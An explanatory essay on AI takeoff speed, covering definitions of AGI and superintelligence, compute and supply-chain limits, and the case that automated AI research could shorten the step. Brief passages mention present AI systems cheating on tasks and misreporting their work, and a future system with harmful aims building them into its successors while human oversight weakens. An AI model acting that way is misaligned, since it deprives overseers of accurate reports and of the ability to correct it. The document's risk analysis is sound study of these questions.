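# How long the step from AGI to superintelligence might take, and whether automated AI research could shorten it

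## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and what counts as the step between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as human experts. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Researchers call the period between the two "takeoff", and they disagree about whether it would last months, years or decades. They disagree partly because they have different views on whether AI progress has to wait for new chips, data centres and power stations, or whether AI systems that do AI research could speed it up without them. They also define the start and end of takeoff differently.

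The statistician I. J. Good set out the case for a short takeoff in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", in which human intelligence "would be left far behind". The argument doesn't specify how long each round of design takes or how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, and most of the present dispute is about those two quantities.

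Researchers now call Good's loop recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term broadly. It applies whether AI gives human researchers a little help or does all the work, and whether the gains fizzle out or explode. By this definition the loop is already running, and the open question is how strong it will become.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was built for, then machines with the combined capacity of the whole computer science community, then machines with many times that capacity. He allowed roughly a decade for each of the two steps. In his feedback loop, artificial computer scientists would make computing hardware cheaper, which would make it affordable to run more of them. Recent arguments for a short takeoff mostly rely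 on a feedback loop in software instead.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written before the turn of the century, Bostrom described a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, social skills included. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorted takeoffs by length. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom wrote the speed as a fraction:

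rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, a system's rate of improvement is optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). Once AI does the research, optimisation power grows as the AI gets better, but progress still slows down if recalcitrance grows faster. Forecasts with medians near one year, which are considered aggressive today, count as moderate in Bostrom's classification.

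### Where the clock starts and stops

The term AGI goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. The term has never had one threshold. OpenAI's founding charter refers to systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at human level or above, which leaves open what "most" means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differing definitions.

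Some definitions of AGI use an ordinary person as the standard. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult and score AI systems on ten abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10%. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. They distinguish this standard from what they call economy-level AI, which would need the specialised know-how that people are paid for. A system could pass their test and still be unable to do the work of an AI research laboratory, so if the step to superintelligence is measured from their AGI, it may begin well before AI can automate AI research.

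*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets the bar for AGI lower still and the bar for superintelligence much higher. Its AGI matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, while its superintelligence has to beat large organisations of experts. For example, the superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. A system at expert level across the board, which is AGI in the sense given at the top of this section, would already be partway from the report's AGI to its superintelligence. The forecast time for the report's step ought therefore to be longer than for the step from expert level to somewhat above the best expert, even if both forecasters agree on every fact about AI.

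*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the most detailed set of markers. It divides the route to superintelligence into four milestones, three of which concern AI research alone.

| Milestone | What the system does | How good it has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, while people still choose the experiments | On 5% of the company's compute, 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers, each working 30 times as fast as its top coder |
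| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher | The same numbers and speed |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than any human | A lead over the best researcher twice as large as the best researcher's lead over the company's median, with the same numbers and speed |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than any human | A lead over the best professional twice as large as the best professional's lead over the median in the field |

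Kokotajlo and Lifland count these leads in doublings. Suppose the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, which is two doublings. A superintelligent AI researcher's work then has to be worth sixteen times the best researcher's, which is four more doublings. The required lead therefore depends on how widely human talent varies in a field, and it is fairly small where the best professionals are only slightly better than average.

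They measure the step from the superhuman coder, a system that may still be poor at choosing research directions and at everything outside AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) revises the ladder and starts from an "automated coder" that can replace a company's entire coding staff. It also adds a milestone just short of superintelligence, for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This milestone is the closest match to AGI on either ladder, but on this account it comes after AI has been doing AI research for some time and much of the acceleration is over. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts takeoff from a point in between, the superhuman AI researcher.

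Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures a period that ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. It runs from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year. "Automate" means that enough copies can run to replace everybody who does the task. Davidson concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might take AI to 5%, and at 50% it might already be transforming the economy. At 20%, he estimates, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

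Davidson's median of about three years and Kokotajlo and Lifland's median of about one year cover different periods, because his ends at AGI and theirs continues to superintelligence. Davidson gave only a side estimate, of less than a year, for the step from AGI to superintelligence.

Definitions explain only some of the variation in how long the step might take. With the same milestones in every run, the AI Futures Project's model sometimes reaches superintelligence within months of the superhuman AI researcher. In other runs, the loop of AI speeding up AI research dies out, and superintelligence comes only once more compute is available.

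### How developers make a frontier model

"Compute" means computing power, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Developers use it at every stage of making a frontier model, which is one of the most capable models of its time.

The process starts with pretraining. Developers train a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, on an enormous amount of text and other data. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the network gets slightly better at predicting the next piece of data. A long training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Post-training then turns this predictor into a useful system. For mathematics and code, developers have the model attempt many problems, check the answers automatically, and adjust the network to favor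 the approaches that led to correct answers. This takes compute both to generate the attempts and to adjust the network.

Companies run experiments before and during the main training run, because they don't want to risk months of chip time on an untested idea. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch of a typical month at a leading company, most of the compute goes to the main run. Teams of researchers share the rest, and each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that do well move on to larger tests, and the best end up in the main run.

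Running the finished model takes compute too. The number of copies a company can run depends on how many chips it has and how much computation each copy needs. Once a company has trained a model that is good at research, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, without the years it takes to educate and recruit human researchers. But the copies' experiments also need chips, so a company with a fixed supply has to divide it between running researchers and running their experiments.

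### Effective compute, hardware and software

A developer can get a better model by using more compute or by using compute better. Effective compute puts the two on one scale: it is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a new training method reaches last year's results with a third of the arithmetic, the same chips do the work of three times as many. Davidson breaks the quantity down further for the largest training run:

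effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" here means the quality of the training algorithms. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add.

Genewein and colleagues estimate each factor from the trends of the past decade. Better chips have increased computation per dollar about 1.5-fold a year, spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year. The evidence for the algorithmic gains includes the falling amount of computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Multiplied together, the three factors give 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase in effective compute each year. This figure is uncertain, and they also cite an estimate of sixfold for recent algorithmic gains, which would raise the product above 20.

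The first two factors are hardware and the third is software. If a developer could buy no more chips and chips stopped improving, only the threefold gain from software would remain, which is a little under half of the total growth measured in powers of ten. Even that may be an overestimate, because human researchers achieved it while their compute for experiments kept growing. A software intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that AI systems doing research could improve software so fast that progress would accelerate dramatically on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

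Chan and colleagues, like Kokotajlo and Lifland, concentrate on software because its feedback loop is faster. A developer can use a better algorithm almost at once, but chips with a better design have to be manufactured and installed in data centres, which takes years.

Effective compute measures input, and there is no settled rule for converting it into ability. Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes. If each equal gain in ability needs ten times more effective compute than the one before, tenfold growth a year brings steady, unspectacular progress. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, the same growth makes ability rise exponentially. Two people can therefore accept the same figures for chips and algorithms and still disagree by many years about when superintelligence will arrive.

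### Why the length matters

A short takeoff leaves less time to find and fix what goes wrong. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, argue that dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than defences against them, particularly where a defence depends on slow physical work. AI might speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer the vaccine. They also expect human oversight to weaken. People who no longer do the research lose the chance to notice faults and the expertise to correct them, and a system with harmful aims could build those aims into its successors. Institutions would come under strain too, since checks on power work only while no state or company can vastly outthink the rest. Ord adds that faster growth turns a lead of a few months over a rival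 into a much larger gap in capability, and that bigger jumps between models deprive society of the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. Chan and colleagues allow that AI might also speed up safety research, and that superhuman ability might appear in a few narrow fields long before it becomes general, which would give some warning. Laboratories, regulators and competitors could react to each generation of models during a takeoff of ten years, but would have to rely on what they had already prepared if it took only a few months.

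### Where AI stands, and the three positions

In December 2026, AI is very strong in mathematics and coding and uneven elsewhere. The results that Genewein and colleagues list include a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. But these systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport their own work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

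Some argue that the step from AGI to superintelligence will take many years because it is limited by how fast chips, data centres and electricity supply can be built. The main opposing view is that automated AI research, together with better use of existing chips, could shorten the step to a few years or less. Others accept that AI is speeding up its own development but expect the gains to build up gradually, without a sudden break from recent progress.

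## The case that chips, data centres and power set the pace

Each generation of frontier models has used far more computing power than the one before. If the step from AGI to superintelligence requires another large increase, people will have to manufacture the chips, build data centres to hold them and find the electricity to run them. Each of these jobs takes months or years, and some can't start until others finish.

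Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on AI models, chips and data centres, has worked out this argument in the most detail. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) argues that "compute is strongly correlated with model capabilities", so slower growth in compute should mean slower progress in AI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), also from Epoch AI, concludes that the recent growth of compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Dylan Patel, head of the market research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that compute is the biggest bottleneck and that chip manufacturing will set the limit by the end of the decade. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also stressed scale, telling Satariano, Mozur and colleagues at the New York Times that "capabilities emerge at larger scale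 that didn't occur at smaller scale".

Epoch expects a slowdown, and Patel was discussing the supply of chips. None of these sources claims that superintelligence can't be reached until more infrastructure is built. That stronger claim also depends on two premises: that superintelligence takes much more effective compute than AGI, and that better software can't make up most of the difference on existing chips. Supply-chain data can show how fast compute can grow, but not whether either premise is true.

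### How fast the stock of chips is growing

AI chips differ in computing power, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts them in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. A Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

In August 2026 Satariano and colleagues put the world's stock of AI chips at about 20 million, up from 2.4 million in March 2024. They reported that Epoch AI expected the stock to double roughly every nine months and reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. The 20 million figure was probably already out of date, since Epoch AI gives the same number for all the chips sold by the end of 2025. On the same trend, total sales by the middle of 2026 would be nearer 30 million. Of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running at that point if chips take three months to install,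 and about 12 million if they take six.

The nine-month doubling refers to the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter. Epoch AI finds that these additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The total stock has grown a little faster, roughly tripling in 2025, but its growth will slow towards 2.5-fold a year if additions keep growing at that rate. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown in additions, though they aren't statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

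### Why bigger projects take longer

In Epoch's 2025 estimates, a project's lead time (the time between planning it and using the result) rises steeply with the amount a company wants to spend on compute.

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Close to none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
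| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Get a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Get a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to a project's lead time. A thousandfold expansion of a $10 billion cluster would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn, so investors expand in smaller steps and wait to see the returns on each before paying for the next. Longer projects therefore mean longer waits between investments. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. At its recent growth rate, it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but Epoch estimates that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

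There are ways around some of this. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and better tests of a model's economic value might let investors judge a project before it is finished. Epoch accepts these points and says the effect might be half as large as it estimated, but still expects a slowdown. More than a year after that forecast, the slowdown is hard to see, as new capacity is still growing 2.5-fold a year and the largest buyers' spending is on its earlier trend.

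Because chips and data centres have long lead times, if the step from AGI to superintelligence took a year, it would run almost entirely on chips and buildings ordered before it began. The developer could do little to increase the supply during that year, though earlier orders would keep arriving.

### Chip factories, packaging and memory

Patel thinks chips are the slowest part of the supply chain. A chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced AI chips, has little spare capacity. Patel says Google asked it for more after demand for its Gemini models jumped in late 2025, and TSMC replied that it had sold out and could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026.

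Part of the recent growth came from chipmakers moving capacity from phones and personal computers to AI, which was much quicker than building new factories. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the largest maker of memory chips, so Patel thinks little capacity is left to move.

After fabrication, a packaging process called CoWoS joins the processor to its memory. Packaging was the main bottleneck a few years ago, but it is much simpler than making the chips, and manufacturers expanded it fairly quickly. Memory is in shorter supply. A data centre that draws one gigawatt and uses Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 170,000 wafers of memory, compared with about 61,000 wafers for the processors and other logic. Patel expects memory makers to double or triple their prices again.

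Patel expects that by 2028 or 2029 the limit will be a single type of machine. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest features of a circuit on a wafer, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Patel calculates that it takes about three and a half of them, working for a year, to make a gigawatt's worth of chips. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced kind, and each passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes nearly 600,000 passes a year.

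Chipmakers have 250 to 300 of these machines. ASML makes about 70 a year, and Patel expects it to reach only a little over 100 a year by 2030, even with aggressive expansion. That would bring the total to about 700, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if chipmakers used them for nothing else.

This limit is high. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, so in 2030 the industry could in principle add nearly seven times as much in one year. The shortage of EUV machines would slow growth more after that. Adding 100 machines a year to a stock of 700 is growth of about 14%, so to keep new capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, the industry would have to more than double the computing power it gets from each machine every year. Patel's calculation ignores improvements in the machines, which have been substantial, but nothing in his account comes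 close to a doubling every year. On these numbers, manufacturing would only weakly constrain a takeoff that starts in the next few years, but it would be a much stronger constraint if the takeoff started in the 2030s.

ASML's customers could easily pay for more machines, since the machines needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion and the data centre they make possible costs about $50 billion. Patel gives two reasons why ASML still can't grow faster. Suppliers have lived through booms and busts, and few of them believe that demand will reach 200 gigawatts a year. The machine is also extraordinarily complicated. Its light source hits droplets of tin with a laser three times, its lenses come from the German firm Carl Zeiss, and each of its four main parts depends on suppliers who need a long time to expand. If suppliers came to expect that much demand, ASML could grow faster, but only after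 several years.

### Buildings, electricity and permits

Data centres have been quicker to build than many people expected. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was equivalent to 80,000 H100s. The record for power has doubled every ten months. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which held the record for a time, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Some projects are slower, such as Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expected in 2025 to take four or five years.

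Electricity is harder to assess because people often use the same term for a national shortage, in which a country couldn't generate enough energy, and a local one, in which a particular site can't get a large, dependable supply by the time its chips arrive.

Satariano and colleagues report that data centres worldwide used 64 gigawatts in 2025, about as much as Germany, and that SemiAnalysis expects them to use four times as much by the end of 2030. The International Energy Agency forecasts a smaller rise, to a little more than double by the end of the decade, according to Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?*. The experts in that article mostly describe a local shortage. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School says that the overall supply of energy is adequate but that companies lack "reliable, firm capacity at the right place and the right time". Firm capacity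 is power that a customer can count on at any hour, unlike the output of a solar farm without storage.

Local power shortages arise because developers build data centres faster than utilities can build the infrastructure to supply them. A large data centre can draw as much power as a city, and connecting it may require new transmission lines and substations, which take years to build. In northern Virginia, many data centres draw on the same grid, which makes each new connection harder. Where the grid has no spare power, someone has to build a power plant. Large plants in the United States have historically taken two to six years to construct, although Epoch AI expects AI companies to build them in two or three.

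Many developers now spend money to get around the limits of the grid. Google acquired Intersect, which builds solar and storage projects next to data centres in Texas. Google is also putting down deposits on turbines. Microsoft signed a long-term deal for power from a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart. Others take over cryptocurrency mines, which already have large grid connections and cooling. Hut 8, which started as a Bitcoin miner, is developing one of the five sites that will house Anthropic's new chips.

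Patel is confident that such methods will work, because power plants and data centres are far simpler than chip manufacturing. Kandek (2026), in *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh*, notes an estimate of about 20 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in the United States in 2026. Prices also support Patel's view. A gigawatt of data centre costs around $50 billion, so its owner can afford to pay well over the usual rate for electricity that arrives on time. But on-site generation has a queue of its own, because the turbines and other equipment also come from factories with limited output.

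A comparison with China also suggests that chips matter more than electricity. Fortune (2025) reported that the analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI centres and found that people there took the supply of power for granted, while Goldman Sachs warned that the American grid could severely hold back the industry's growth. Yet American companies are far ahead in computing power, largely because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had computing power equivalent to about 1.16 million H100 chips, excluding smuggled chips and those used abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre.

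The comparison also shows how much developers can do with fewer chips. Epoch AI describes open models such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's as not too far behind the leaders in quality. If compute determined ability as tightly as the case for a long step requires, China should be much further behind with such a small share of the world's chips. This may be partly because following is easier than leading, in which case the example is weaker evidence about a developer trying to go beyond every existing model.

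Permits and public opposition are the least predictable part of construction. Federal environmental reviews in the United States took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch expects the current government to be more lenient. Residents in many places have protested against data centres over their effects on electricity prices, water and the environment, and made data centres an issue in the 2026 midterm elections. A refusal in one town needn't reduce the national total if the developer can build elsewhere, but sites with enough power are limited.

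### Whether the money will last

Few industries have ever spent money as fast as the companies that own the largest data centres. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion in 2027. Satariano and colleagues cite a similar Goldman Sachs estimate of $750 billion for 2026, up from roughly $400 billion in 2025.

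In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the five companies' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw down savings. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck and cites projections that data centres will cost close to $7 trillion by 2030. The economist Philippe Aghion told the New York Times reporters that technological revolutions have regularly produced bubbles that burst. Railways and the internet went on to transform the economy after their crashes, but construction slowed for a while. A similar crash during a takeoff could delay the hardware by years.

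Against this, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annual revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme, got lenders to provide nearly all of it. Separate companies borrow the money, buy the chips or build the data centres, and repay the debt from the rent Anthropic pays. Investors committed $34.5 billion for the chips. Broadcom, which supplies them, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Google gives similar support to the data centres.

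Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The deal is good evidence of that for the next year or two, but weaker evidence for a much larger expansion. The same lenders hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, and at the first deal's price the chips alone would cost about $700 billion. The guarantees also come from companies that profit from selling the chips, so a slump in AI would make them less able to pay just when lenders needed them to.

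Epoch AI argues that the size of the economy limits how long compute can keep growing at its current pace. AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Leading developers have quadrupled their compute each year partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they use most of those chips, quadrupling would require total AI investment to more than double each year, even allowing for better chips. Three doublings from $1 trillion would take it to about 8% of today's world output. Epoch thinks this could happen only if AI were already making the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

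### A thousandfold gap at constant rates

Suppose that superintelligence takes 1,000 times as much effective compute as AGI. Nobody knows the true number, and this one was chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If the stock of chips doubles every nine months and nothing else improves, ten doublings take 90 months, or 7.5 years.

Software also improves. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, which is about sixfold a year and matches the higher of the two estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite. In nine months, chips contribute one doubling and software two, so effective compute doubles every three months and the thousandfold increase takes 2.5 years. With the lower estimate, a threefold gain a year, it takes about 3.4 years. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a much larger gap.

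| Assumed gap in effective compute | Chips alone | Chips and software gaining threefold a year | Chips and software doubling every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 5.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000-fold | 7.5 years | 3.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 15 years | 6.8 years | 5.0 years |

The example treats the world's chips as if they all served one purpose, but OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. A developer's compute can therefore grow faster than the world total. If two companies that together hold a fifth of the world's compute quadruple their supply each year while the total triples, their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five.

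Training runs can grow faster still, because a developer can give a larger share of its chips to one run and let the run go on for longer. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute grows a thousandfold in 4.3 years, even without better software. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found in 2024 that there would probably be enough chips by 2030 for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations, about 1,800 times the size of the run that produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. But both sources of extra growth have limits. A developer can't give a run more chips than it has, and runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Epoch AI expects developers to reach that length around 2027.

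AI research competes with customers for the same chips. Demand for AI output appears to be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it grows about 3.4-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A developer that needs customer revenue to pay its lenders can't easily switch its data centres to research. However, counting chips in H100-equivalents may understate how well new chips run finished models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which matters if agents are doing the research.

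The constant rates are the least realistic part of the example. Chip growth could slow for the reasons above, or speed up if AI improved chip design and manufacture. If software kept doubling every 4.5 months, a slowdown in chips would make little difference. The thousandfold step would take 3 years instead of 2.5 if chips doubled every 18 months instead of every nine, and about 3.7 years if the supply stopped growing. The slowdown would matter much more if software progress depends on having more compute for experiments. If halving the growth rate of chips also halved that of software, the step would take 5 years.

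The case for a long step therefore depends more on whether software can keep improving without new fabs than on how slowly people build them. Anson Ho, who helped write Epoch's argument about lead times, is open to that possibility. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) consider it "actually quite plausible" that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated all of AI research, because the bottlenecks they have studied don't clearly seem strong enough to stop it. They are less sure how soon such an AI could build new physical technologies.

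## The case that automated AI research makes the step short

The case for a short step rests on a software feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe. Suppose a company trains a model that matches its expert researchers. The company can run many copies at once on its chips and have them look for better algorithms, training data and code. Their discoveries let the company train a more capable model, or run more copies on the same chips, and the improved model can start the next round without waiting for more chips.

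Earlier technologies also had feedback loops, such as better chips running better chip-design software, but people still do much of the work in between, so faster tools speed up only part of the process. Chan and colleagues think AI research could be different because AI systems would take over a growing share of the tasks, so each improvement would speed up more of the process. They also point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. This suggests that labour matters, but adding researchers might not speed up progress as much as losing them would slow it. A company that lost nine-tenths of its researchers would struggle to use its chips, but if it had ten times as many, most of them might be left waiting for chips.

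Once AI does all the research, any gain in efficiency enlarges the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that even the current pace of improvement would expand it a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If better software explained the whole decline, the workforce would grow a hundredfold in between eight months and a little over two years. Cheaper hardware explains part of the decline, so growth from software alone would take longer.

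Supporters of this view also expect AI to automate AI research before most other work. This research happens on computers, its results are often easy to measure, and AI companies know the job well because their own staff do it. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), describes the job as reading papers, coming up with questions, running experiments, interpreting the results and starting again. Aschenbrenner notes that some of the biggest advances were simple, such as adding a layer's input back to its output, or fixing a bug in earlier work on how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data.

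### How many researchers the existing chips could run

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. To work out how many tokens a day of research takes, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The size of the workforce is the first number divided by the second:

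10¹³ tokens a day / (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is 20 million researchers, while frontier companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues say a researcher-day could take ten times more or fewer tokens, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The figure depends on three assumptions: that a model as good as a top researcher will cost about as much to run as today's models do, that OpenAI will use all its capacity for running models on research, and that a benchmark run is a fair measure of a day's work. The range reflects only uncertainty about the number of tokens, so the true uncertainty is wider. But even if a researcher-day took ten times as many tokens, the expert-level model cost ten times as much to run, and the company kept 90% of its capacity for customers, there would still be about 20,000 AI researchers.

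A company might not want to run that many. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that AI companies spend roughly 60% of their compute on customers, 30% on training the next model and 10% on experiments. If the chips for AI researchers had to come from experiments, a company should run no copies at all when experiments limit progress and the copies' ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers. It could take the chips from customers instead, but would lose revenue. The 20 million is therefore a measure of capacity, and the quality of the AI researchers may matter more than their number. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) expects each leading company's effective workforce to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, far fewer than 20 million.

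Davidson reached a similar figure by another route on the blog Planned Obsolescence, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which he assumed were spread over four months, and generating one token takes about 10¹² operations. The chips that trained it could therefore generate about 3 million tokens a second, enough to work on 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each. A model with ten times as many adjustable numbers, trained on ten times as much data, takes a hundred times as much compute to train but only ten times as much to run, so the chips that train it can run ten times as many copies. After two such steps up from GPT-4, the training chips could work on 30 million tasks at once.

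The table puts the three estimates in the same units.

| Estimate | Tokens generated per day | Tokens per hour of expert work | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, for a model two steps beyond GPT-4 | 26 trillion | 36,000 | 30 million, working day and night |
| Aschenbrenner, for 2027 | 24 trillion | 6,000 | 100 million, working day and night, with half the chips kept for experiments |
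| Chan and colleagues, for OpenAI in 2026 | 10 trillion | 62,500 | 20 million, working eight-hour days |

The three estimates of token supply are within a factor of three of each other, although Davidson and Aschenbrenner were forecasting and Chan and colleagues estimate what one company can generate now. The researchers differ much more over how many tokens are worth an hour of an expert's time. Aschenbrenner based his figure on the speed of a person's inner monologue, about 100 tokens a minute by his estimate. The models in the benchmark used about ten times as many, which is a good reason to prefer the lower workforce estimates.

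A company could also run fewer copies of a model at higher speed. Aschenbrenner cites a calculation by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt which implies that one copy running 25 times as fast could replace 125 copies. That cuts the total work to a fifth, but some research has to happen in sequence, and a few fast researchers are more useful for it than many slow ones. Aschenbrenner thinks a company could run about a million copies at 100 times human speed, so each would do a year of human work in less than four days.

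### A decade of progress in a year

Aschenbrenner used his workforce estimate to argue that superintelligence could follow AGI in less than a year. Algorithmic efficiency had been improving by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, which adds up to five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold, over a decade. He thought automated researchers could make that decade of progress in a year or less. He estimated that the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student, took about as large an increase in effective compute. He asked readers to imagine another such jump starting from a system already as good as the best AI researchers.

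Aschenbrenner's argument works even if extra research effort has sharply diminishing returns. Replacing a few hundred human researchers with 100 million faster, automated ones would increase research effort roughly a millionfold, but the argument only requires progress to become ten times faster. If each tenfold increase in effort made research just 1.5 times faster, six such increases would be enough.

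With the supply of chips fixed and software improving threefold a year, a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes a little over six years. If software progress were ten times faster, the same gain would take about seven months, and a millionfold gain about 14 months. So if Aschenbrenner is right about the tenfold speed-up, even a large gap between AGI and superintelligence could be crossed quickly.

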